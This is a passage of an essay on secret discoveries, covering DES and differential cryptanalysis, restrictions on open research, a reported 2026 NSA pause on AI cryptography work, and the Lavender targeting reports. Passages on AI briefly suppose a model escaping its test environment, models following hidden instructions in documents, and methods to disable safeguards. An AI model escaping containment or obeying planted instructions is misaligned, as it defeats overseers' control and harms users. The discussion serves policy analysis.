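DES narrowly withstood differential cryptanalysis because its designers knew about the attack. Coppersmith disclosed in 1994 that IBM's team had understood it by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. For any nonzero input difference, they allowed no more than eight of the 32 possible input pairs to produce the same output difference. An attacker's prediction of the output difference therefore had at most a one in four chance of being right at each S-box whose inputs differed. Other rules made small differences spread quickly to more S-boxes, and one limited the three-box pattern.

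IBM published the whole cipher but not these rules. Coppersmith writes that IBM withheld them after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and so would have weakened an American advantage over other countries.

Keeping this secret damaged trust in the cipher. At a government workshop in September 1977, experts judged DES to be sound but complained that they could not fully assess it without the design rules. IBM replied that the NSA had found sensitive information in its tests and had asked the company not to discuss it. Many people suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

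The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported its staff's conclusion that IBM had designed the cipher and that the NSA had not tampered with it. The summary did not describe the attack that explained the secrecy, and readers had no way to test the finding about the S-boxes until Biham and Shamir provided one twelve years later.

### What the 56-bit key traded away

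The committee also found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. The NSA had argued for 48 bits against IBM's 64, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so going from 64 bits to 56 reduced the work of searching all of them by a factor of 256.

Researchers without secret knowledge could see the risk that someone would break DES by trying every key. At a workshop in August 1976, officials said this would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought a purpose-built machine costing $10–12 million could do it in between six months and ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The Senate staff reported that most of the scientists they consulted thought DES adequate for at least five to ten years.

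IBM and the NSA had therefore protected the cipher against an attack that few people knew about, while making it easier to break by trying every key. Critics suspected the NSA of wanting a cipher that thieves could not break but that the agency could afford to break itself. The Senate's findings neither prove nor exclude that motive, since an agency could want both strong S-boxes and a short key. In any case, the key became the weaker part of the cipher. Coppersmith judged in 1994 that trying every key was still much easier than linear cryptanalysis, a new attack by Mitsuru Matsui that needed less data than Biham and Shamir's. By then, some users were encrypting everything three times with two keys to make up for the short key length.

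### How long rediscovery took

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Lag | Secret work disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years 5 months | 1997 |
| The RSA method | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 5 months | 1997 |
| Key exchange | Between January 1974 and August 1976 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 3 months to 2 years 10 months | 1997 |
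| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 (IBM) | Summer 1990 (Biham and Shamir) | About 16 years | 1994 |

The lag for key exchange is uncertain because Ellis recalled that Williamson wrote the method down much later than he thought of it.

Open researchers rediscovered public-key cryptography relatively quickly, probably because they could see the problem it solved. Businesses were putting their records on computers and sending them over lines that others could tap, and Hellman described commercial interest in encryption in 1978 as "almost explosive". The mathematics of primes was also public. Open researchers found the RSA method ten months after Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, while GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's note. This comparison and Williamson's unanswered questions suggest that a larger community works faster, though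 a single comparison cannot prove it.

Open researchers took longer to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, even though the full design of DES was public. As early as 1976 they had reverse-engineered several of the S-box rules, but they did not find the attack that explained them. The attack was also hard to discover by studying DES, because the designers had made the cipher so resistant to it. Progress came from FEAL, a weaker cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a four-round version of FEAL by comparing the encryptions of related messages. Open researchers also kept some of their own work secret. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES without revealing how it worked.

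### The cases missing from the table

These lags come only from discoveries that open researchers made again and the original discoverers later disclosed, so the table leaves out any that outsiders have still not made. Ellis wrote that agencies normally release such secrets only once further secrecy has no benefit, which makes release more likely after someone outside has published the same thing. GCHQ disclosed its work twenty years after RSA was published, and Coppersmith made his disclosure four years after Biham and Shamir published theirs.

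Counting only disclosed cases could make rediscovery look much faster than it is. Suppose an agency made ten discoveries in 1975, and outsiders matched five of them after five years but still haven't found the rest. If only the five matched discoveries were disclosed, a historian would report an average lag of five years, even though the other five had stayed secret for more than fifty.

There may be other cases that have not been confirmed. Schneier's textbook, *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, recounts that Shamir challenged Coppersmith to deny having found any stronger attack on DES since, and that Coppersmith stayed silent. He may have found one, or he may only have not been free to discuss it. Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, said in a speech that the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, an article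 in Times Higher Education, nobody has verified this. The NSA did regard Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified when they published it, so it may already have known the idea from its own work or from the British.

The table also omits discoveries that open researchers made first, such as the knapsack scheme. Linear cryptanalysis may be another, since Coppersmith could not recall IBM's design rules including the stronger rule that would have done most to block it. The two cases of rediscovery therefore show that it happens and can take sixteen years, but they cannot be used to estimate the share of secrets that outsiders find.

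### Safety findings inside classified AI programmes

How quickly outsiders rediscover a secret finding in AI should depend on whether they have something similar to study. If an agency finds that language models in general follow instructions hidden in documents, university researchers can find the same thing in a public model. The same is true of the template fault in the invented intelligence agency's ranking model. Public models would give researchers something to study, as the FEAL cipher did for differential cryptanalysis. Outsiders might never find a fault that appears only after training on secret radar data, because they would have no similar model to examine.

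DES also shows that an agency can share a protection without sharing the reason for it. From 1977 to 1990, DES protected the banks that used it against differential cryptanalysis, although they had never heard of the attack. Similarly, a company whose cleared staff learn of a fault in a classified deployment could fix the same fault in its public model without explaining why, if the agency allowed it.

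Other designers do not get that protection. *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"* (Gilmore, 1990) reports that the attack Biham and Shamir presented in August 1990 broke FEAL-8 and reduced versions of Lucifer, Snefru and N-Hash. The designers of those systems did not have IBM's rules. Even someone who copied DES but swapped in random S-boxes would have unknowingly made it much weaker. Similarly, an insurer's model fine-tuned to rank claims could have the same fault as the intelligence agency's model, and the insurer would have no reason to test for it. Neither would an allied military, or another programme in the same government whose staff had no "need to know".

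An agency can have a good reason to keep a discovery secret. The NSA wanted to preserve a technique that worked against foreign ciphers, and a method of misleading AI models could be just as useful against an adversary's. But adversaries can make the same discovery, and they have no reason to announce it. From 1974 to 1990, any foreign service that worked out differential cryptanalysis could have used it against civilian ciphers without their users knowing. An agency that keeps a fault in AI models secret exposes every organisation that uses a similar model to the same risk.

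Open researchers may repeat secret discoveries sooner now that AI does some of the searching, and two AI companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. But AI models change much faster than ciphers did. DES stayed in use for decades, so its users still benefited when an attack became public after sixteen years. Even the three and a half years between Cocks's discovery and RSA would span several generations of frontier models, and a warning that late might concern systems that had already caused harm and been retired.

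## Government attempts to restrict open research

Even if a government keeps its own discovery secret, an outsider can make the same discovery and publish it. American officials have therefore tried repeatedly to keep outsiders' work secret too, through patriotic appeals, criminal law, patent orders, voluntary review and export licences. In 2026 they turned to research at AI companies.

### The missing fission papers

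Physicists themselves made the first attempt to restrict publication. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing results that could help someone build a bomb. The effort ended because one group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published anyway in the spring of 1939. It reported that each fission releases several neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible.

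Efforts to keep fission research unpublished went better in 1940, when Germany was at war with Britain and France. Szilard withheld a paper in February, and Gregory Breit, an American physicist, organised a committee to which journal editors sent manuscripts on fission. No law required editors or authors to cooperate, but authors agreed to delay publication, and some journals recorded the date a paper arrived so that its author could later claim priority.

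The most important withheld result was the finding by Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, which slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so the finding meant that graphite would work well. Szilard pressed a reluctant Fermi not to publish it. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, quote Quist's judgement that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

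This is probably the best evidence that withholding a single paper can matter. But the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle worked out that impurities could have spoiled the measurement, and army officials thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. The American paper would have settled the physics but not the argument about cost.

The halt in publication also alerted a Soviet physicist to the secret work. Georgy Flerov, who had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, was serving in the air force in early 1942 when he looked through recent foreign journals in a university library. He expected to find responses to his discovery, but found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

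Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the bomb by then, so it is hard to tell how much Flerov's letter changed. His inference was still correct, and he needed no spies to make it, because the absence of any papers on the subject showed an attentive reader that it had become important. Withholding only the carbon measurement kept a number secret without revealing that importance.

### The Atomic Energy Act and *The Progressive*

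The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced voluntary silence with legal restrictions. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. Offenders can go to prison, and the government can ask a court to block publication. In the Act's early years, scientists complained that they could not tell what they were allowed to publish or even discuss, and some asked for explicit lists of what the law did not cover.

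Officials later loosened the rule for some research. People could openly study new ways of separating isotopes until a method showed a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. The research then became secret, at "adolescence" instead of at birth, and anyone whose method succeeded could lose the right to discuss it.

The main test of the law came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's account of the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the design from unclassified books, interviews and visits to factories. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear weapons. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data, no matter where Morland had got the information, and that it could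 help other countries build the bomb.

In March, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only restrict the press for a time. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read the secret evidence. Its editors refused clearances because accepting them would have limited what they could print, so they could not read parts of the case against their article.

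The injunction did not last long. Researchers for the defence found reports containing hydrogen bomb details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much of the same information in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter in September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

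No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. By suing, the government also confirmed to foreign readers that Morland's account was close enough to the truth to be worth suppressing. Mark and Scher describe the same difficulty with leak prosecutions. A public trial can reveal more secrets than the leak did, so officials often prefer to punish leakers quietly through their employers.

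### Patent secrecy orders

Patent law lets the government restrict an invention before it becomes public. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency believes disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An inventor who then describes the invention to others or applies for a patent abroad can go to prison for up to two years. The agency can renew the order every year. Inventors may ask for compensation.

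In 1977, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied with David Wells for a patent on an encryption device. The National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research, had paid for some of the work. The NSA prompted the Patent Office to impose a secrecy order, so Davida risked prison if he discussed his research with students. He and his university protested publicly, the government withdrew the order within months, and the patent appeared in 1980. An inventor who had less support or was less willing to talk to reporters might have kept quiet for years.

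Secrecy orders can also discourage future work. The economist Daniel Gross measured this effect in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), a study of the Patent Office's secrecy orders during the Second World War. The orders covered about 11,200 patent applications and were most common in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Officials cancelled nearly all of them at the end of the war, so Gross could look for effects that outlasted the secrecy.

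Gross compared firms' later patenting in the technical classes where they had received secrecy orders with their patenting in other classes. Firms moved away from the affected classes, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the hidden inventions and led other inventors to build on those inventions less. But the orders appeared to keep sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

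Officials chose the inventions for their military value, so a fall in military demand after 1945 could explain some of the shift. Gross's comparison only partly addresses this problem, because the affected classes may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, a few years of secrecy seem to have changed what companies chose to invent for fifteen years. If restrictions on AI safety research had a similar effect, the main loss might be studies that researchers never started, which could not be recovered by declassifying research later.

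### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

The NSA had less power over academic cryptographers because they seldom needed patents. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of their work, and warned that papers on encryption might break the export laws. He did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but journalists soon found out. The letter brought the dispute to public attention. Hellman presented his group's work at a conference that autumn despite the threat.

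Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that year, considered asking Congress for a law like the Atomic Energy Act. He judged that it could not pass and sought an agreement instead. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members came from scientific societies and the NSA. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review:

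1. The NSA would tell researchers which subjects concerned it.
2. Authors would send the agency their manuscripts on those subjects before publishing.
3. The agency would reply promptly, explaining any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed.
4. If an author disagreed, a small advisory committee with clearances could examine the paper and give an opinion.
5. The author and the journal would then decide, and neither would have to obey.

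Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could draw a clear line around cryptography, which overlaps with number theory, computer science and communications, so the review would tend to spread into those fields. He also thought that restraints would weaken data protection for businesses and citizens, and that the NSA should protect its position by staying ahead of other researchers. The majority could answer that without an agreement Congress might pass harsher restrictions. Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, has called voluntary review the best compromise anyone found.

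The system lasted about a decade. Its weakness showed in 1989, when Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Merkle describing new ciphers. The agency objected, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, held the paper back. A reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who put it on the internet. By then, commercial demand for encryption was growing fast, and too many people worked on it for a private understanding between one agency and a few journals to work.

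The NSA could also use research funding to restrict open research. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not pay for part of a project because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman objected because he feared that the agency would then control publication. Such pressure is harder to challenge in court than a ban, since no researcher has a right to a particular grant.

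### What made researchers comply

The last major attempt to restrict open research before AI used export licences. American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so sending it abroad required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, had written an encryption method called Snuffle. Publishing the code where foreigners could read it counted as an export, so Bernstein sued. A district court ruled in 1996 that computer code can be constitutionally protected speech, and an appeals court agreed in 1999 for source code, the form that programmers read. The appeals court later withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the case set no binding precedent.

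| Instrument | Whom it could reach | Why they complied | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence on fission | Physicists in friendly countries | Fear of a German bomb | From 1940 until the Manhattan Project took over |
| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone under American law | Prison and court orders | Still in force, but about six months against *The Progressive* |
| Patent secrecy order | Inventors who apply for a patent | Prison and the loss of the patent | Months for Davida, up to several years in wartime |
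| Voluntary review | Authors and journals that agreed to it | Goodwill and fear of a stricter law | About ten years |
| Export licence | Anyone sending encryption software abroad | Risk of prosecution | Until the government relaxed the rules in 2000 |

These attempts worked best when few people could do the research and those people wanted something from the government or shared its fears. Legal force mattered less than one might expect. The Atomic Energy Act is the strictest measure in the table, but it delayed a journalist's article by less than a year. The voluntary silence on fission carried no penalties, yet it kept a crucial measurement from German scientists through the war.

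Frontier AI companies are in some ways more like the physicists of 1940 than the cryptographers of 1989. Only a few companies have the most capable models, and several of them sell to the military. But their staff come from many countries, and Chinese companies develop similar systems.

### The 2026 cryptography pause

While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption methods used on the internet. According to the companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

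Officials and the companies kept the matter private for months. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), conversations had been going on since the summer, and Google had also reported unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA then asked for a pause in cryptography research. It wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times account relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Reuters, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also reported that Anthropic had held back such work since October and that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. Reuters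 relied on two anonymous sources, only one of whom gave the October date. VandeHei, who names no sources, writes that it is unclear whether every company paused. The joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause.

On 2 December, the NSA publicly warned operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It did not say which existing methods were weak. The NSA and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

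Outsiders soon had a good idea where to look for the problem. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people after a briefing to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used method. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his advice, along with reports that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery. A foreign codebreaker could draw much the same kind of inference from this as Flerov drew from the journals. This time, though, the government had a strong reason to give the hint, because users will not replace their encryption without a warning.

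The NSA is now considering longer-lasting rules. According to the Reuters report, it has shown AI companies proposals that would:

- require American security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research
- give the NSA a first look at significant findings from AI-assisted codebreaking
- limit the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods.

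Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The clearance rule would be the most unusual, because governments often require clearances for private employees on secret contracts but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One of the sources said that some non-American cryptographers might even lose access to their own results after officials classified them.

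### Would restrictions buy time?

The first argument for restrictions is that the research could be stolen. The companies secure their own systems, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. Pausing the research limits what a thief could take. Secrecy also gives users time to replace weak encryption methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such research and who sees the results.

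Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies when a discovery threatens systems in use (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she distinguishes delaying the publication of a result from slowing the search for results. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field, as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

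Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that others in the industry agree that controls would harm national security. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) also argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed.

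Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after their statement, and most organisations will take longer. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applied to codebreaking, a Chinese laboratory could find the same weaknesses well before most users had switched, whether or not American companies paused. But the estimate is for models in general, and a laboratory with an equally good model might not look in the right place.

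Withholding the attack is easier to defend than stopping the research. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. New encryption cannot protect messages already copied, so each year that an attack stays secret helps protect them, even after everyone has switched. Stopping research, however, might let adversaries find other weaknesses before Americans do. The companies withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings, but in the joint statement they also quoted Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

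### Private review of unreleased models

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. The administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", he writes, in what resembles a secret regulatory regime. He approves of the arrangement but does not name the models or give dates, tests or legal grounds. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether officials formally blocked a release or raised concerns that led a company to withdraw a model itself.

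Such reviews could make models safer, because the NSA has people with clearances and deep technical skill who could test for dangers that a company is not allowed to know about. But a rejected model is evidence about how AI systems fail. If officials turned one down because it escaped its test environment, researchers elsewhere would want to know what it did and whether other models do the same. Private review leaves that information with one agency and one company. It also lets a government reject a model for political or commercial reasons without having to defend the decision in public.

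### From codebreaking to alignment research

The proposed rules concern cryptography, but the reasons for them would also apply to some alignment research. Suppose a university group finds a phrase that makes most language models misjudge any document containing it. Developers need to know the phrase to fix their models, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret, as the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis. If a rule let the agency review the research before publication, it could ask the group to delay publishing.

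Limits on commercial models could affect safety researchers sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Safety researchers often ask one model to search for ways to make another misbehave. If companies blocked this use too, outside researchers would lose a useful tool, while the companies' own staff could keep it.

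Some researchers worried about AI want much broader restrictions. Mark and Scher propose that the government classify dangerous AI research much as it classifies nuclear research, keeping some findings secret until officials release them. They argue that algorithms are to AI what nuclear science was to the bomb, and that controls on models alone would not stop the ideas behind them from spreading. But the basic science of fission was already public in 1940, and much of the science behind today's AI models is public too, a difficulty they only partly acknowledge.

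Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check compliance with an international halt to frontier AI research. He lists 28 mechanisms, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors, AI systems that inspect code, and government review of papers before publication. He estimates informally that a criminal ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. But he also cites a finding that about half the new techniques in two leading models from 2024 took fewer than eight advanced chips to develop. Inspectors would be unlikely to find every group with so little hardware.

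Scher leaves open which research governments should ban, and the effect on safety would largely depend on that choice. He distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which could continue under monitoring. Alignment studies could fall into either group. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research and became a standard way to make commercial models more useful. A reviewer looking for advances in capability could reasonably stop a paper on such a method, even if it was meant to make models safer. Davida raised the same objection to controls on cryptography in 1981.

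### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are most suspicious of a "prior restraint", a government order that forbids speech before it happens. The Supreme Court held in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that such orders are presumptively unconstitutional, with narrow exceptions such as for publishing troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm before allowing such an order.

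Mark and Scher expect courts to apply that test to any scheme for classifying private AI research. They think the Constitution clearly protects academic research and probably protects corporate research, though perhaps less strongly. This protection likely covers algorithms, because people write and discuss them, but not model weights, which nobody reads as a message. The government could therefore restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of a paper about it.

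A working attack on the encryption that banks use might meet the test, because a criminal could use it immediately. A paper showing that models sometimes deceive their users almost certainly would not, because the harm would depend on what many other people did later. Cases between these two are harder to judge, such as a reliable method for disabling the safeguards of every major model. Judge Warren's 1979 decision shows that a frightened court may side with the government in such a case, at least for a time.

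Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could classify private AI research, because courts now expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. None of the reporting on the NSA's proposals identifies such a law.

An agency may not need to compel secrecy if AI companies agree to it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that a former CIA officer had to honour his promise to submit his writing for review, even though his book contained no classified information. People who accept a security clearance also sign secrecy agreements, so requiring clearances could bind researchers whom the government could not otherwise easily silence. University researchers could refuse to sign and still publish, but staff at an AI company, who are often the only people with full access to the most capable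 models, would have to sign or leave the work.

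## How outsiders have studied secret programmes

Outsiders can observe a secret programme even when publishing about it is banned. Bomb tests scatter debris that anyone can collect, governments release some of their records, and insiders talk to reporters. People without a clearance have learned a lot from all three sources, but could check some of the evidence much better than the rest.

### What the fallout from Castle Bravo revealed

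In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Ash fell for hours on the Lucky Dragon No. 5, a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. Its 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died six months later. When the boat reached port, Japanese scientists analysed the ash.

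The bomb's design was secret. Its popular name suggested that most of its energy came from fusion, which joins light atoms such as hydrogen, and not from fission, which splits heavy ones such as uranium. The ash pointed to a different design:

1. It contained large amounts of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms. Time's *The U-Bomb* argued that a bomb powered mostly by fusion would have left far less of them.
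2. It also contained uranium-237, which barely exists in nature. This isotope forms when a very fast neutron hits an atom of ordinary uranium-238 and knocks a neutron out of it.
3. Fission releases few neutrons that fast, but fusion releases many. Fusion neutrons must therefore have hit a large amount of ordinary uranium.
4. Such fast neutrons also split uranium-238, which slower ones rarely do. The bomb had therefore worked in three stages, in which a fission explosion set off fusion, and the neutrons from fusion then split a layer of uranium around the fuel.

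Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, published this explanation in 1955, based on the Japanese data. A Soviet scientist reached the same conclusion that August. Emanuel (1955), in *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, inferred the fission-fusion-fission design from fallout data. *Time* magazine also found a hint in the language of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme and had always called the bomb "thermonuclear", never a hydrogen bomb.

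This is unusually strong evidence, because several laboratories could measure the same ash and only a nuclear explosion could have produced it. But half of any uranium-237 decays in about a week, so roughly three-quarters of it had gone by the time the boat docked. The ash also could not show how the first explosion compressed the fusion fuel, which Howard Morland was still working out from other sources in 1979.

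### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey used fallout to study how nuclear tests were affecting the public. Strontium-90, a fission product, behaves chemically like calcium. Rain carried it onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk absorbed the strontium into their bones and teeth. A baby tooth forms before birth and in infancy and changes little afterwards, so it records how much strontium-90 the child took in around that time. Children shed these teeth a few years later, so a laboratory can analyse them without harming anyone.

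In December 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of St. Louis scientists and citizens, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. It worked through schools, churches, scout groups, libraries and dentists, and collected 320,000 teeth over 12 years, according to History News Network. Parents sent each tooth with details such as when and where the child was born, and the child got a badge in return. A laboratory at Washington University's dental school sorted the teeth by the child's date of birth and measured the strontium in batches, because a single tooth contains very little.

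The first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen steadily in the teeth of children born during the early 1950s. Later results showed a much larger rise. The average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. Levels were also higher in St. Louis than in most of the other American and Canadian areas studied.

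The families were volunteers, mostly from one region, so the survey could not give a national average. It was much more reliable for showing change over time, because similar families sent in teeth each year. It measured exposure, not illness, so it did not establish how many children the fallout had harmed.

Some accounts credit the survey with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The University of North Carolina's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* cites the 50-fold increase and credits the findings with leading to the treaty. The 50-fold figure cannot have contributed, because children lose their first baby teeth at about six, and those born in 1963 had none to send until about 1969. President Kennedy and the Senate could have known only about the earlier, smaller rise.

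The committee sent its findings to Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. But Kennedy was already seeking a treaty, negotiations had begun in 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given both sides a strong reason to finish them. The government also had its own data, because the Atomic Energy Commission had been collecting human bones since 1953 to measure strontium-90. It did this in secret at first, and some of the bones came from dead babies whose parents had not consented.

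The survey probably did more to build public support. Eric Reiss, a Washington University physician, presented its results when he testified to the Senate in favour of the treaty, which senators then approved 80 to 19. Parents had also taken part in the research and had less reason to distrust it than official reassurances. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept building weapons.

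### Records that governments chose to release

Outsiders can learn much more from official releases than from debris, but the government usually decides what goes into them. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army published a history of the Manhattan Project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission, the methods of separating uranium isotopes and the reactors that made plutonium. It left out how the plutonium bomb worked and most of the chemistry and engineering.

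General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report partly to tell his scientists what they could now discuss. They were free to talk about anything in it but had to keep the rest secret. The report was largely accurate, but it gave a distorted picture because readers learned a lot about the physicists and little about the chemists and engineers, whose work was still secret.

The army's first version mentioned an unforeseen "poisoning" effect that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from running. Princeton University Press dropped the sentence from its edition, but the Russian translation kept it, so anyone who compared the versions could see which fact the army regretted releasing.

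The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had much more independence. Between 1945 and 1947, government-funded doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, almost always without telling them what it was. A congressional report described these and other experiments in 1986 but attracted little attention. Then Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, spent years identifying the patients and published their names and stories in November 1993. Two months later President Clinton set up the committee, made up mostly of outside experts, and ordered agencies to search their files on its behalf.

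The committee's final report, in October 1995, identified about 4,000 radiation experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Many used small doses that were unlikely to have hurt anyone. The committee also found that officials had classified some of the records to avoid embarrassment and liability, rather than because they would have helped an enemy. In an April 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered officials to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

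Today's American rules forbid that, but the 1947 memo stayed out of public view for more than four decades. The committee could not fully reconstruct most of the experiments because agencies had lost or destroyed many records. Even so, its findings are far better evidence of wrongdoing than anything in the Smyth Report, because the committee chose the questions and the agencies had to look for the answers.

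### The Lavender reports

Leaks can come out while a programme is still running. On 3 April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an AI system called Lavender that the Israeli army was using in Gaza. They relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names. Intelligence staff knew the system was only 90% accurate, but they spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. Fortune (2024) repeated these claims but said it could not verify them. The Conversation reports that one officer described taking 20 seconds per target and being a "rubber stamp".

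The 90% figure probably means that nine in ten people on the list had some link to a militant group. If so, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed had no such link, and nobody outside the army can say how many of those 3,700 it attacked. The figure can hardly mean that Lavender classified 90% of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people correctly, because that would imply 230,000 mistakes, far more than everyone on the list plus any plausible number of missed militants.

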